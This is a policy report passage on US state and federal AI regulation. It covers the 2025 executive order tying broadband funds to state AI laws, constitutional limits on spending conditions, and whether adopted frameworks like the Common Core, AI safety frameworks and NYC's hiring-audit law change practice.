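*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) combines lawsuits with threats to withhold grant money. In it, Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI expects the task force to argue that such laws interfere with trade between states or that federal regulations already override them.

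Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, to bar the states that have them from leftover broadband money. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for bringing fast internet to places that lack it. About $21 billion will remain after states have paid for the connections, partly because the administration cut costs.

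The other threat is to discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who gets the money. Each agency must consider whether to give them only to states without conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. Race to the Top similarly used grants to influence state policy, but it rewarded states for adopting policies rather than for avoiding them.

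The only state law that Trump singled out in the order was Colorado's 2024 act. Most of the follow-up came late:

| Instruction | Due in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the litigation task force | January 10 | The Justice Department issued a memo on January 9 |
| List onerous state laws | March 11 | Commerce had published nothing by spring |
| Set conditions for leftover BEAD money | March 11 | Commerce had not settled them by September |
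| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a draft on July 1 |

The first two rows draw on S&P Global and Jenner & Block (2026). The delay over BEAD may last much longer. In September, NTIA, which runs the program, decided to spend some of the leftover money on homes that earlier plans had missed, and put off guidance on other uses until it knew the cost. Settling the list of homes could take up to 97 days, bidding 90 and federal review another 90, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The work could run into June 2027, counting from the September 3 notice, and many legislatures will have finished another session by then.

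The Justice Department has mostly joined lawsuits brought by others. In mid-June Fortune (2026) reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money, though in April the department had moved to join xAI's case against Colorado. It argued that the state violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In August the department also filed a statement in xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in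 fight against nudify ban* (2026).

The FTC (2026) argued in its draft statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. By then Colorado had already replaced its act.

### Bills that legislators held back

Legislators' own statements are the clearest evidence that the threat worked. In Virginia, Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, told colleagues in February that no AI bill could be allowed to put the state's BEAD broadband money at risk. Cardinal News (2026) reports that the committee postponed bills on companion chatbots and on insurers' use of AI. Hayes also turned one of his own bills into a study.

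Hayes first said that over $800 million was at stake, roughly what Virginia would have left over from its BEAD allocation. By May, WHRO (2026) quoted Hayes giving a figure of $1.48 billion, which is the whole allocation. The order applies only to the leftover money, so the later figure overstates the threat.

In Missouri, Republican Senator Joe Nicola's bill to make people or companies, never the AI itself, liable for harm that AI causes stalled as lawmakers feared losing about $900 million in rural broadband funds. *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Nicola thought the money was the main source of opposition, though at least one colleague also disliked regulation on principle. In Louisiana, Representative Vincent Cox withdrew two bills, including one to protect musicians from AI copies of their voice or likeness, after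 the governor said that federal officials opposed them. "Our rural parishes need broadband," Cox explained, according to *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

States applying for Race to the Top could look up how many points a policy was worth, but legislators in 2026 had no list of which laws counted as onerous, so a cautious one had reason to treat any AI bill as a risk, even one about singers. The order's exemption for child safety laws applies only to the national law Trump wants Congress to pass, and its funding provisions contain no exemption. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children, but Virginia's committee still put off a bill on chatbots and minors.

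Virginia senator Saddam Salim, whose insurance bill the committee postponed, did not accept that money was the real reason. He called the order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly anyway. He did not think the bill would have cost the state its funds and said the state could have sued if it had.

The White House also opposed some bills directly. Utah's HB 286 would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. The White House called it "an unfixable bill" in a one-sentence memo of February 12, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The Senate sponsor told KUER (2026) that the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Utah's session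 ended three days later without passing the bill. In Florida, Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026), AI bills promoted by Governor Ron DeSantis struggled in the House, whose speaker preferred to let the federal government lead.

### Fewer states, nearly as many laws

The effect looks smaller nationally. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, partly because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Ten of the states without a new law were also still in session.

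The threat to broadband funding does not clearly explain which states held back from passing AI laws. States that had passed them had less at stake, averaging $742 million in BEAD funding compared with $921 million for the rest. But California was still in session and likely to pass a law, and counting it among the states with laws reverses the gap, to $874 million for those states and $780 million for the rest. Party control made little difference either. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control had passed AI laws, as had 69% of those under full Democratic control.

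The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. Fourteen states, eight under Republican control and six under Democratic control, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, up from only California and New York in 2025. States also passed 28 laws on data centres, which Trump had also exempted from the proposed national law. Brennen thinks both subjects would have drawn attention anyway, but that the exemptions may have weakened the order's chilling effect. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, and only Illinois passed a full frontier safety law.

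The count of laws probably understates the order's effect, because a postponed bill on insurers counts the same as a bill that never existed. But the order did not stop states from legislating on AI.

### What the Constitution allows

The federal government can't simply order a state legislature to pass a law, but Congress can pay states to do so. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The justices set out limits on such conditions:

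1. The spending must serve the general welfare, which courts almost always leave to Congress to judge.
2. The condition must be clear, so that states know what they are agreeing to.
3. It must relate to the purpose of the money. Highway funds passed because teenage drinking causes road deaths.
4. It must not make states violate some other part of the Constitution, for example by discriminating on the basis of race.
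5. The financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found for the first time that Congress had used a funding condition to coerce states. The Affordable Care Act asked states to extend Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes, and a state that refused could lose all its Medicaid money. That was over 10% of the average state's budget, whereas South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Chief Justice Roberts called the Medicaid threat "a gun to the head". The Court let states refuse the extension and keep their existing funds.

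Louisiana tried a similar argument against the Common Core. In August 2014 Governor Bobby Jindal, an early supporter of the standards, sued the US Department of Education. He argued that Race to the Top grants and No Child Left Behind waivers coerced states and broke laws against federal control of what schools teach. But Louisiana had chosen to apply for Race to the Top and had won only about $17 million. In September 2015 a federal judge, Shelly Dick, refused to block the programs because the state had not shown that its participation was involuntary. Jindal's successor, John Bel Edwards, dropped the case after taking office in January 2016.

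Three months after Jindal lost in court, Congress banned the federal government from using grants or waivers to promote particular standards, which gave states that disliked the pressure more than they had won in the courts.

### Would the 2025 order survive in court?

The answer depends on which money the administration withholds.

| Question | Leftover BEAD money | New discretionary grants |
|---|---|---|
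| Did states know the condition when they accepted? | No, it came years later | Yes, if the agency announces it first |
| Does it relate to the grant's purpose? | Doubtful for most AI laws | Varies by grant |
| Is the pressure too great? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Did Congress authorise it? | Doubtful | Varies by grant |

States joined BEAD under a 2021 law that contains no condition about AI laws. Trump seems to have anticipated the question of purpose, since the order requires Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. Commerce might be able to show this for a law that affects how companies run networks, but it is hard to see how a law protecting a singer's voice slows down laying cable.

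The states' weakest argument is that the funding conditions are coercive. Missouri would face a one-time loss of $900 million, less than 2% of a single year's state budget. That is more than South Dakota risked in *South Dakota v. Dole*, but far less than the Medicaid funding at stake in *NFIB v. Sebelius*.

The states' best argument is that *Dole* and *NFIB* concern conditions set by Congress, and a president has no separate power to add new ones. In 2018 a federal appeals court relied on this principle to stop Trump from withholding grants from places that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision linking broadband money to AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*. The administration would probably answer that the 2021 law gives Commerce wide discretion over leftover funds.

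New competitive grants are legally safer. Congress let the Department of Education write most of the Race to the Top rules, and an agency with similar freedom could probably give points to states without certain AI laws. For now, though, states have little to challenge, because a court may not hear a case about a rule that Commerce has not written. A legislator who fears losing the money has to decide on an AI bill without knowing how a court would rule.

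### How three states left room for a federal rule

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier safety laws expecting that federal rules might follow, and the laws let developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead. Morrison Foerster describes the process as similar in each state.

1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirement, or stricter.
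2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. Following the federal standard then counts as complying with the state requirement, and breaking it is a violation of state law.

Because California can recognise federal guidance documents, nonbinding guidance could become enforceable against any developer that chooses to follow it. Suppose a federal agency published voluntary guidance on reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California, which normally allows 15 days, recognised it. A developer that chose to follow the guidance but reported on the fifth day would break California law, even though no federal law required a report.

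The clauses differ mainly in scope. In California and New York, a federal standard can replace only the rules on reporting incidents. Illinois can also accept a federal substitute for its safety framework and audit requirements. If Congress passed a law on safety frameworks, a developer might use it to comply in Illinois but would still need to meet California's and New York's own framework rules.

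The clauses also give the states some legal protection. Courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides a state law by implication because companies can't sensibly follow both, and this is harder to argue when the state accepts the federal standard. But the clauses wouldn't help if Congress expressly overrode state laws, and they don't affect whether a state loses its broadband money.

### One national rule or many state ones?

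The case for a single national rule is strongest for the most capable models. A company trains such a model once and releases it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. The harms also cross borders. One of the Missouri senators worried about the broadband money pointed out that residents would go across state lines, and a cyberattack can do damage in another state without anyone traveling there. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and classified information that states lack. Support for federal action extends well beyond the White House. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

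Trump's argument in the order, that 50 sets of rules would burden start-ups, is weaker. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) notes that only 26 of the 136 AI bills states enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. The three frontier laws are almost the same and apply in full only to the largest developers. The argument is stronger for laws on hiring, lending or insurance, where a small company selling one product in many states could face several sets of rules.

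The strongest argument for letting states experiment is that a state can correct a mistake faster than Congress can. Colorado replaced its AI act two years after passing it, before the act had taken effect. Congress was due to revise No Child Left Behind in 2007 but did not do so until 2015. If Congress had copied Colorado's 2024 act for the whole country, companies might have been bound by it for much longer. States can also learn from each other. Salim described the usual practice as seeing what other states do, then replicating "what's good" and taking out "what's bad".

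State experiments with AI rules need some variation and someone to measure the results, and states have not always had both. New York and Illinois, for example, copied California's law before it had been tested.

A federal minimum that states may exceed would keep much of the benefit of both a single rule and state experiments, though companies would still face some differences between states. The White House instead wants a national law that overrides state AI laws in conflict with its policy. None of the three main proposals before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. The funding threat discourages states from acting while there is still no national rule to replace the laws they might have passed, so it provides neither a single rule nor an experiment.

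## Do adopters change what they do or only what they write?

When a state board adopts a school standard or a company publishes a safety framework, the immediate result is a document. Teachers may then change their lessons, and engineers may test their models for longer. If they carry on as before, the adoption is an example of decoupling.

### Why documents and conduct come apart

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why sensible people let practice differ from written policy. A school or hospital survives partly because outsiders believe it is properly run, and they judge that by features they recognise, such as certified staff, approved courses and written policies. Those features follow general rules, while the work varies from case to case. A government-mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. If the head teacher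 enforced it to the letter, those pupils would be taught badly, but openly dropping it would damage the school's standing. The head teacher can most easily avoid both problems by keeping the curriculum on paper, letting teachers use their judgement and not inspecting lessons too closely, since inspection would mostly record broken rules.

An organization's practices can differ from its written policies without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan describe a "logic of confidence", in which managers, staff and outsiders all assume that everyone else is acting in good faith.

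The assumption lasts longest where results are hard to check. Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can inspect each car, and a court can condemn a bad one, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A school may therefore be able to keep quality rules that look right but don't work, which a carmaker could not do.

On this account, decoupling is most likely when an outsider rewards the document but can't see what the adopter does. Race to the Top met both conditions, because states earned points for adopting the Common Core before teachers had used it. Frontier safety frameworks nearly meet them, because officials and customers can read the frameworks but usually can't watch a company test its models.

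### What changed in Common Core schools

Lee and Wu (2017), in *Is the Common Core Racing America to the Top?*, looked for changes in states' pass marks, in how schools organised their teaching and in pupils' results. They used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with little at stake for schools, as their benchmark. If 73% of pupils pass the state's own test but only 35% are proficient on the national one, the state has set an easy pass mark.

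Lee and Wu tracked that gap in grade 4 and 8 reading and mathematics from 2003 to 2015. They compared the 42 states that had fully implemented the Common Core by 2015 with the other eight.

| | Common Core states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the state's pass mark | Fell until about 2009, then rose, with a jump in 2015 | Fell, then rose later and by less |
| How far schools said they followed state standards | About 3.9 out of 4 throughout | About the same |
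| How far schools said they used state or district test results to plan teaching | Fell | No significant change |
| Results on the national test | Slow gains | Slow gains, with no significant difference |

States clearly raised their pass marks, by a national average of about one point on Lee and Wu's scale between 2009 and 2015. In a state whose national results stayed the same, a one-point rise would cut the share of pupils passing the state test from 73% to 50%. The rise reversed the earlier decline in pass marks under No Child Left Behind. Waivers from that law may also have helped by removing the threat that had made easy tests attractive. Race to the Top winners did not raise their pass marks significantly more than other Common Core states.

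Pupils' results did not improve faster in states that had adopted the standards. Lee and Wu also saw "some evidence of policy-practice disconnect" in the schools' answers, but the survey question is a poor test of this. Schools already scored 3.9 out of 4 in 2009, before the Common Core existed, so their scores had almost no room to rise. A principal who followed the old standards in 2009 and the new ones in 2015 would have given the same answer both times, even if every lesson had changed.

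Evidence about teaching materials is more informative. In a 2013 survey by Achieve, which Lee and Wu cite, 40 states gave schools guidance on the new standards and 30 offered materials for voluntary use, but only five required schools to use particular materials. Lee and Wu also cite Davis, Choppin and colleagues (2013), who found that most middle school mathematics teachers were still using textbooks that predated the standards. The reason seems to be more that states adopted the standards faster than anyone could supply the books than that teachers were quietly resisting.

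The national test results are old and cover an early period. By 2015, ten of the 42 states had used the Common Core for one year and 26 for two, so an eighth-grader that year had spent most of school under the old standards. The comparison group was also small, and some of its states had been influenced by the Common Core. Minnesota used the English standards, and Indiana had adopted the Common Core and then replaced it with something similar. Lee and Wu's results therefore count against a large early gain, but their comparison could easily have missed a small gain or loss.

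Other research from those years is mixed. Lee and Wu report that Boser and Brown (2016) found larger gains in many states that took standards-based reform seriously, while Polikoff and Porter (2014) found only a very weak link between pupils' results and how closely teachers followed state standards.

### Did AI companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it limited staff access to the model weights. A company scored a point on a question if it had published enough evidence of the practice by the end of 2024.

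The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did best where a promise cost little:

- All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising.
- All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had all joined the same US government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had visible arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.
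- Fourteen earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produced either.
- Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. They also do not show whether a company tested its models because of the promise or would have done so anyway. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, so nobody was collecting better evidence.

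The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because they included a promise to publish a safety framework. Nine months after the February 2025 deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one. Decoupling does not describe these cases, because it requires a published policy.

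Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 companies that had published them. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The marks are deliberately harsh, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that airlines refined over decades. A fairer benchmark is the 54% that a company would have scored by copying the best practice of its competitors on every criterion.

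The wording of the frameworks matters more here than the scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that adopt a firm rule and then depart from it, but a company with a vague enough framework never has to break it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

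California's S.B. 53 has given some of these promises legal force since January 2026, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. They graded only the texts of frameworks written before the law took effect. Grading the new ones the same way would show whether companies promise less when breaking a promise can cost them money, but checking whether they keep their promises would require access to their records and staff.

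### What happened under New York City's hiring law

A law with fines should change behavior more than a voluntary promise does. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year, these employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that they use the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

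The audits report an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat anything lower as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

Early compliance looked low. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to applicants.

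Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Suppose two retailers buy the same software to score applicants. One lets the score count for more than anything else, while the other has a recruiter give it the same weight as the interview. The law covers only the first, but an outsider can't tell from their websites which one that is. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where an audit is missing and nobody outside the company can tell whether the law requires one.

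Employers also have a financial reason not to publish poor impact ratios. The fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a poor ratio on the employer's own website would help the plaintiff. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. This may be because most tools are fair by that measure, or because employers with worse ratios didn't publish them.

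More audits appeared later, but they remained rare. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 audits by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law. Most audits showed no ratio below 0.8, but many lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that including those applicants could often have put the tools below 0.8. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, erasing the previous year's record.

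The state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

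The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations would let the agency check whether employers describe their hiring processes accurately. Until it does this regularly, nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### A simulated test of the NIST framework

No organisation has to report on whether it follows the NIST AI RMF, so there is less direct evidence about it. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, simulate employees in four roles at a consumer lender. Each simulated employee received the NIST framework and one of three problems: a borderline loan refusal with a weak justification, an apparent racial or similar disparity in lending, or staff who had begun relying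 too much on the system. The system was either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a chatbot-style assistant for loan officers. Five runs of each combination gave 120 responses, which a language model then scored.

Every response showed a good understanding of the framework and of who was responsible for what. The scores differed on whether the work would help the lender govern the system, for instance by getting a problem to someone who could fix it.

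| Role | Responses with clear governance value |
|---|---|
| Senior executive for the whole company | 30 of 30 |
| Executive in charge of one line of business | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| Owner of the AI system | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that executives reason better. Executives have the authority to stop using a system or pay for a fix, and a response scored well only if it connected the problem to such authority. The scoring rules therefore partly determine the ranking. The responses were also written by a chatbot, and real companies could do better or worse.

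The study is more useful as a description of how a framework can fail even when everyone in a company follows it. For example, the hypothetical lender's model marked down applicants with no phone contract in their own name. The system's owner can spot that variable, measure its effect and document it exactly as NIST recommends, but the lender will keep rejecting those applicants until someone with the power to change the model reads the document and acts on it.

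Only 22 of the 120 responses would plausibly have reduced the risk itself, 17 of 60 for the scoring model and five of 60 for the assistant. None of the 20 responses to loan officers relying too much on the assistant met that standard. A manager can change a scoring model's threshold, but the assistant's problems came from how people used it, which no single setting controls.

### Is paper compliance worth having?

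Defenders of paper compliance argue that a document slowly changes an organisation, because people have to write it and keep the records, and critics can hold the organisation to it. Meyer and Rowan partly agreed, writing that public displays of commitment were "not simply vacuous", because people who back a rule in public also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Howell's finding that states tended to adopt the policies they had promised, even after losing Race to the Top, offers some support.

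Local Law 144 supports the argument about records. Despite its gaps, the law created work for independent auditors and put figures online that no outsider had seen. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the missing data only because there were audits to examine.

The argument about staff looks weaker for frontier AI companies. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic's framework described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk. A company may have such people without mentioning them in its framework, but in that case the framework did not create their jobs.

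Paperwork can also do harm by persuading people that someone has dealt with a problem. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage of Local Law 144 that wrongly told readers companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Job applicants who believed that coverage had less reason to complain, and the city relied on complaints to enforce the law.

The best example of written requirements changing what companies do is the cybersecurity list in Defense Department contracts. Most contractors fell well short of it for years, but because the list was specific, the department could eventually require outside assessors to check compliance and refuse contracts to companies that failed. State agencies that buy AI have mostly not negotiated the right to inspect what vendors do, and assessors would have little to check in a framework full of phrases like "may consider."

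## Who decides what an adopted framework means?

A promise to test a model "as appropriate" means little until somebody decides how much testing is appropriate. The company that wrote the promise usually decides first, but auditors, lawyers, outside evaluators and state officials are starting to offer their own interpretations. Textbook publishers and test makers interpreted the Common Core school standards in a similar way.

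### Two theories of interpretation

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship among a regulator, the company it regulates, and an intermediary that works with the regulator to influence the company. Regulators rely on intermediaries for what they lack themselves, such as technical expertise or people on the ground.

The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, publishes standards for responsible forestry. A logging company that wants to use the council's label hires an accredited certifier, who visits the forest and judges whether the company protects rare habitats well enough. No standard can settle that question for every forest, so in practice the certifier does. Because the company pays the certifier, the certifier has a reason to be lenient.

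The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how regulated organisations shape the law. *Working Law* (2016) starts from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned job discrimination but hardly explained what employers had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up complaint procedures. Personnel managers told one another that these would protect a company in court, although courts had given little sign that they would.

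In 1998 the Supreme Court largely proved them right. It held that an employer sued over a supervisor's harassment can sometimes defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, typically by having a complaint procedure, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use it. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that a law's content comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

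Edelman and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the mere existence of such policies and procedures as a sign that an employer was fair. AI companies could benefit in the same way. If most developers set up a safety committee and their lawyers describe it as reasonable care, a judge with no better benchmark may come to agree, without anyone lobbying for it.

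### Who settled what the Common Core meant in class

The Common Core standards require pupils to support their claims with evidence from what they read, but don't specify how many of a textbook's questions should require this. In 2011, two of the lead writers, David Coleman and Susan Pimentel, gave a figure in guidance for publishers. They estimated that 80 to 90% of the reading standards call for analysis of the text, and concluded that a similar share of the questions should too. Most states had adopted the standards a year earlier, before the two published this figure.

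The standards themselves had involved similar judgements. For *Evidence Use and the Common Core State Standards Movement*, McDonnell and Weatherford (2013) interviewed leading figures in the Common Core project and found that its promoters combined research with other kinds of evidence, depending on their political and policy goals at each stage.

PARCC, one of the two groups of states that built the shared tests, also sorted each grade's mathematics topics into major, supporting and additional ones, which showed teachers where to spend their time. Each state still decided which scores counted as proficient. PARCC reported scores on five levels, and in 2015 Ohio counted the third level as proficient while Illinois started at the fourth. A pupil could therefore be proficient in Ohio but not in Illinois with the same score.

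Publishers mostly decided for themselves whether their books matched the Common Core standards, and many advertised them as aligned. *How Well Aligned Are Textbooks to the Common Core Standards in Mathematics?* (Polikoff, 2015) examined fourth-grade books and found that they put too much weight on procedures and memorisation.

EdReports, a nonprofit, had teachers review 20 mathematics series for kindergarten to grade 8 and published the results in March 2015. It judged that only one, Eureka Math, matched the Common Core standards in every grade. Eureka Math had grown out of lessons that New York State commissioned with its Race to the Top money. Publishers disputed EdReports' method, and EdReports later revised it. The Gates Foundation helped fund both EdReports and the Common Core.

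### What state websites recommended

Few states required schools to use particular teaching materials, but education departments did post links to other organisations' materials.

Salloum, Hodge and Benko (2020), in *State Educational Agencies in an Uncertain Environment*, collected more than 2,000 resources for secondary English teachers from the websites of all 50 states and the District of Columbia between August 2015 and March 2016. For every pair of states, they counted the organisations that both relied on. Arizona and Arkansas, for example, had 19 in common.

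They then asked which pairs shared the most sources, and used DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures to sort the possible reasons:

- For coercive pressure, they recorded whether both states used the Common Core or neither did, and whether both had applied in the first phase of Race to the Top.
- For mimetic pressure, they recorded whether the states were in the same region and whether they took part in the shared tests.
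- For normative pressure, they recorded whether both states' English specialists belonged to the same professional network.

The 51 agencies form 1,275 pairs, but these are not independent observations, since each agency appears in 50 of them. Salloum and colleagues therefore used a method that repeatedly shuffles the states' labels and checks how often chance produces an equally strong link. They found that the coercive measures were related to how many sources two states shared.

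The result is good evidence that federal and national pressure still influenced teaching materials five years after the adoption votes. But "coercive" may be too strong a word for the link with the Common Core. Two states that use the same standards need the same kind of lesson plans, and would probably turn to the same suppliers even if nobody had pressed them to adopt the standards. A state list also shows what officials recommended, which may differ from what teachers used.

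### Who interprets AI frameworks

AI frameworks have more kinds of interpreter than the Common Core had, and most of them are still working out their methods.

**Standards bodies** write texts such as ISO/IEC 42001 through committees of experts, many of whom are paid by their employers to take part. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing European standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies.

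NIST can change how people read its AI RMF by publishing companion documents, such as the Generative AI Profile that Texas law cites. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Commerce Department then renamed it and shifted its focus towards national security and American competitiveness. An administration can therefore change the priorities of the federal bodies that interpret a framework without changing the framework itself.

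Few managers read a statute, so they usually rely on summaries from law firms, consultancies and bill trackers. These summaries are sometimes wrong, as with Ohio's school policy law. The summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill-tracking page, is also wrong. It is marked as verified six days after the governor signed the bill, but it describes a state AI commission that legislators had removed. The text of the law further down the same page doesn't include the commission.

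Advisers can also exaggerate a law's reach. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) found in *Professional Construction of Law* that professional journals for personnel managers and lawyers overstated the threat of lawsuits from dismissed workers. Advisers who do this may win more business, and their clients then do more than the law requires.

**Auditors.** Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a California legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce have pointed out that such standards hardly exist for AI. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to help create the standards they are supposed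 to follow.

**Outside evaluators.** Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models and, increasingly, examine how companies manage risk.

**State offices that read incident reports.** California's Office of Emergency Services will have to decide which reports are urgent, and its reactions will show developers what it expects them to report.

The interpreters differ in whom they answer to:

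| Interpreter | Who pays | Who can end its work | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | The company it certifies | The company, by choosing another certifier | Usually just the certificate |
| Illinois auditor | The developer | The developer, by hiring another auditor the next year | A summary that the developer publishes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not OpenAI, which covers computing and equipment | The pilot ends after six weeks | A report on released models, after redactions |
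| NIST's AI center | The federal government | The administration or Congress | Whatever it chooses to publish |
| California's emergency office | The state | The governor or legislature | A yearly summary without company secrets |

### California's verifiers and auditors

California legislators have repeatedly tried to require AI companies to hire auditors. Early versions of S.B. 53 and of a 2025 law on companion chatbots included the requirement, but the final versions did not. A committee analysis concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could carry out an audit and what standard to use. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that address those questions first.

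S.B. 813 creates a state credential for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one.

1. The state's Government Operations Agency writes the criteria for the credential, after consulting working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The law gives it until January 1, 2028. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, gives a deadline of May 1, 2027, probably because Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the work.
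2. An organisation applies. It lists its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.
3. The agency considers the applicant's expertise, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it would assess.
4. A developer may then hire the organisation at market rates. The fee cannot depend on the result.
5. The organisation sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It can redact trade secrets but must describe what it left out and why.

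The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for instance over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. But it does not have to write a safety standard that every model must meet. Each organization applying to be a verifier proposes its own standard, so what counts as "safe" for a company could depend on which verifier it hires.

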